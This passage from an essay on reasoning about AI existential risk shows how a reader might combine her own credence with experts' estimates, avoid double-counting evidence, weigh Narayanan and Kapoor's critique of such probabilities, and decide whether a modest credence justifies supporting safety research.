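If she averages her credence with the experts' because either she or they may have read the arguments correctly, the weight she gives her own credence is the chance that her reading is the better guide.

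A reader who leans towards epistemic learned helplessness might give her own reading a weight of only 10%, because false arguments about machine learning so often convince her. Her all-things-considered credence would be:

(0.1 × 26%) + (0.9 × 5%) = 7%

A reader who trusts the arguments, perhaps because she knows the field or thinks the experts have barely considered the question, might give herself 90% and end up with a credence of 24%. Although the two readers agree about every point on the list, their credences differ by more than a factor of three. They would gain little from further debate about the 40 points, and should instead test how often each of them falls for false arguments and find out how much thought the experts have given the subject.

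Equal weights are reasonable for a reader who can't tell whose judgment is more reliable. But a reader who has spent a weekend on a question that specialists have studied for years should probably give her own judgment less than half the weight.

She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the experts began at 2%, read the same list as she did, and moved to 5%. If she multiplied her odds by the ratio by which theirs rose, she would get the 48% in the table, but she would be counting the list twice. Their move shows that they think the list is much weaker evidence than she does, which should lower her credence. If they had moved to 5% because of separate evidence, without seeing the list, 48% would be right.

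The same mistake is possible in the other direction. If she had used the researchers' opinions about training to set one of her four probabilities and then averaged the result with a survey those researchers had answered, she would have counted their opinions twice.

Agreement among many sources can hide their dependence on one another. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90% of the models' estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. Since the models aren't independent, a reader who counted each as a separate expert would be far too confident in the 10% estimate.

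### Whether to give a number at all

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore numbers like these. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but no past case resembles extinction caused by AI. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk of large asteroids from physics and thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a theory like that for AI. The third is personal judgement, which people can trust only if the forecaster has a good record.

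Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that no track record could show skill at judging very unlikely events. If two forecasters knew the true probability of everything, but one of them never said less than 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show on a standard scoring rule that this one was worse. So if people forecasting AI catastrophe routinely say 1% when the true probability is one in a million, nobody could tell from their scores. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that these forecasters do overestimate the risk, partly because worried people are drawn to the subject.

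Their calculation is much less damaging for larger probabilities. By the same rough formula, a few hundred forecasts would expose someone who never went below 25%. A record can therefore show whether a person's "26%" usually means something nearer 5%, at least on ordinary questions, but not whether the skill carries over to AI catastrophe. Their complaint about the lack of similar cases still stands, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, supports it. The experts disagreed more about dangers with no historical record, such as misalignment, than about dangers with one, such as cybercrime.

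Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that, given the uncertainty, the risk could also be high, and asked whether policies shouldn't have to help in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is hard to know if the risk is so hard to estimate. They answer part of this in a footnote that puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a respectable principle for governments, but it isn't a reason to think the risk is low.

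Some people go further and argue that nobody can give a valid probability for AI doom, because that would require earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people make about AI risk, records this view. Anyone who holds it has to reject "very unlikely" as well as "26%", because both are probability estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts in principle, and accept that they may help companies and other private decision-makers. A private reader can therefore agree with most of their essay and still work out a number. Her 0.8, 0.6 and 2% are all judgements. The calculation makes them consistent and shows which ones matter, but it can't make them more accurate.

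It is often better to give other people a range than a single number. "Fifteen per cent" suggests a precision she doesn't have, while "somewhere between 7% and 24%, depending on how far you trust my reading of the arguments" shows them what the disagreement is about. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a single probability is informative only if its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and definition of the outcome are clear, so she should state those as well. When she has to choose between actions whose value depends on the risk, she needs a single number, and she should use the average of her range rather than either end.

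### When to stop checking

If she checked one of the 30 lesser points she hasn't looked at, her own-view credence would rise to 28% if the point held and fall to 22% if it didn't. After averaging with the experts' 5%, she would be at 16% or 13%. Hardly any decision depends on that difference, so she can stop checking lesser points.

An unchecked point matters more when the conclusion depends on it. Her own estimate would rise to 36% if the point held and fall to 2% if it failed, so she should check it if she is able to judge it.

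The reader's credence should already reflect how she expects later evidence to change it. In an essay on how beliefs about AI risk ought to change, Carlsmith observes that many people become much more worried each time a new model comes out, even when they already expected AI to improve. He points out that a consistent person should never think it more than 50% likely that her credence will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. So if the reader is at 15%, she should think there is at most an even chance that she will ever reach 30%. If she expects the next few models to move her to 50%, she should raise her credence now.

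A small rise in credence can still be predictable. Suppose someone thinks powerful AI has an 80% chance of arriving by some date and would then carry a 15% risk of catastrophe, so her total risk estimate is 12%. She has an 80% chance of seeing it arrive and raising her estimate to 15%. Carlsmith accepts this kind of exception, but it doesn't allow for large predictable increases.

### Acting on a modest credence

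Zoellner calls his range of 2% to 20% very low. Several people replied that that range was more than enough to act on, and one said it still made AI the most important thing in the world.

A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill more than eight billion people. A measure that reduced a 15% risk by a hundredth, to 14.85%, would save about 12 million lives on average. If the true risk were 5%, the same relative cut would save about four million. Either figure would justify a great deal of safety research, so the reader can support such research without settling her disagreement with the experts.

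Narayanan and Kapoor worry that reasoning like this resembles Pascal's wager, in which an enormous stake outweighs even a tiny probability. Their objection is fair when someone multiplies a one-in-a-billion chance by all the people who might ever live. It is much weaker when the probability is 5% or 15% and the calculation counts only people who are already alive. People routinely buy insurance and change their plans because of risks with probabilities that high.

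The "hundredth" is the weaker part of the calculation, because a credence in catastrophe doesn't show how much any measure would reduce the risk, and some measures might increase it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* likewise acknowledges that its rankings cover how severe each risk is but not whether anything would reduce it. For a measure with large drawbacks, such as a long worldwide halt to AI development, the reader has to weigh the reduction in risk against all the drawbacks, including any delay to medical advances. Her decision could easily depend on whether her credence is 7% or 24%.
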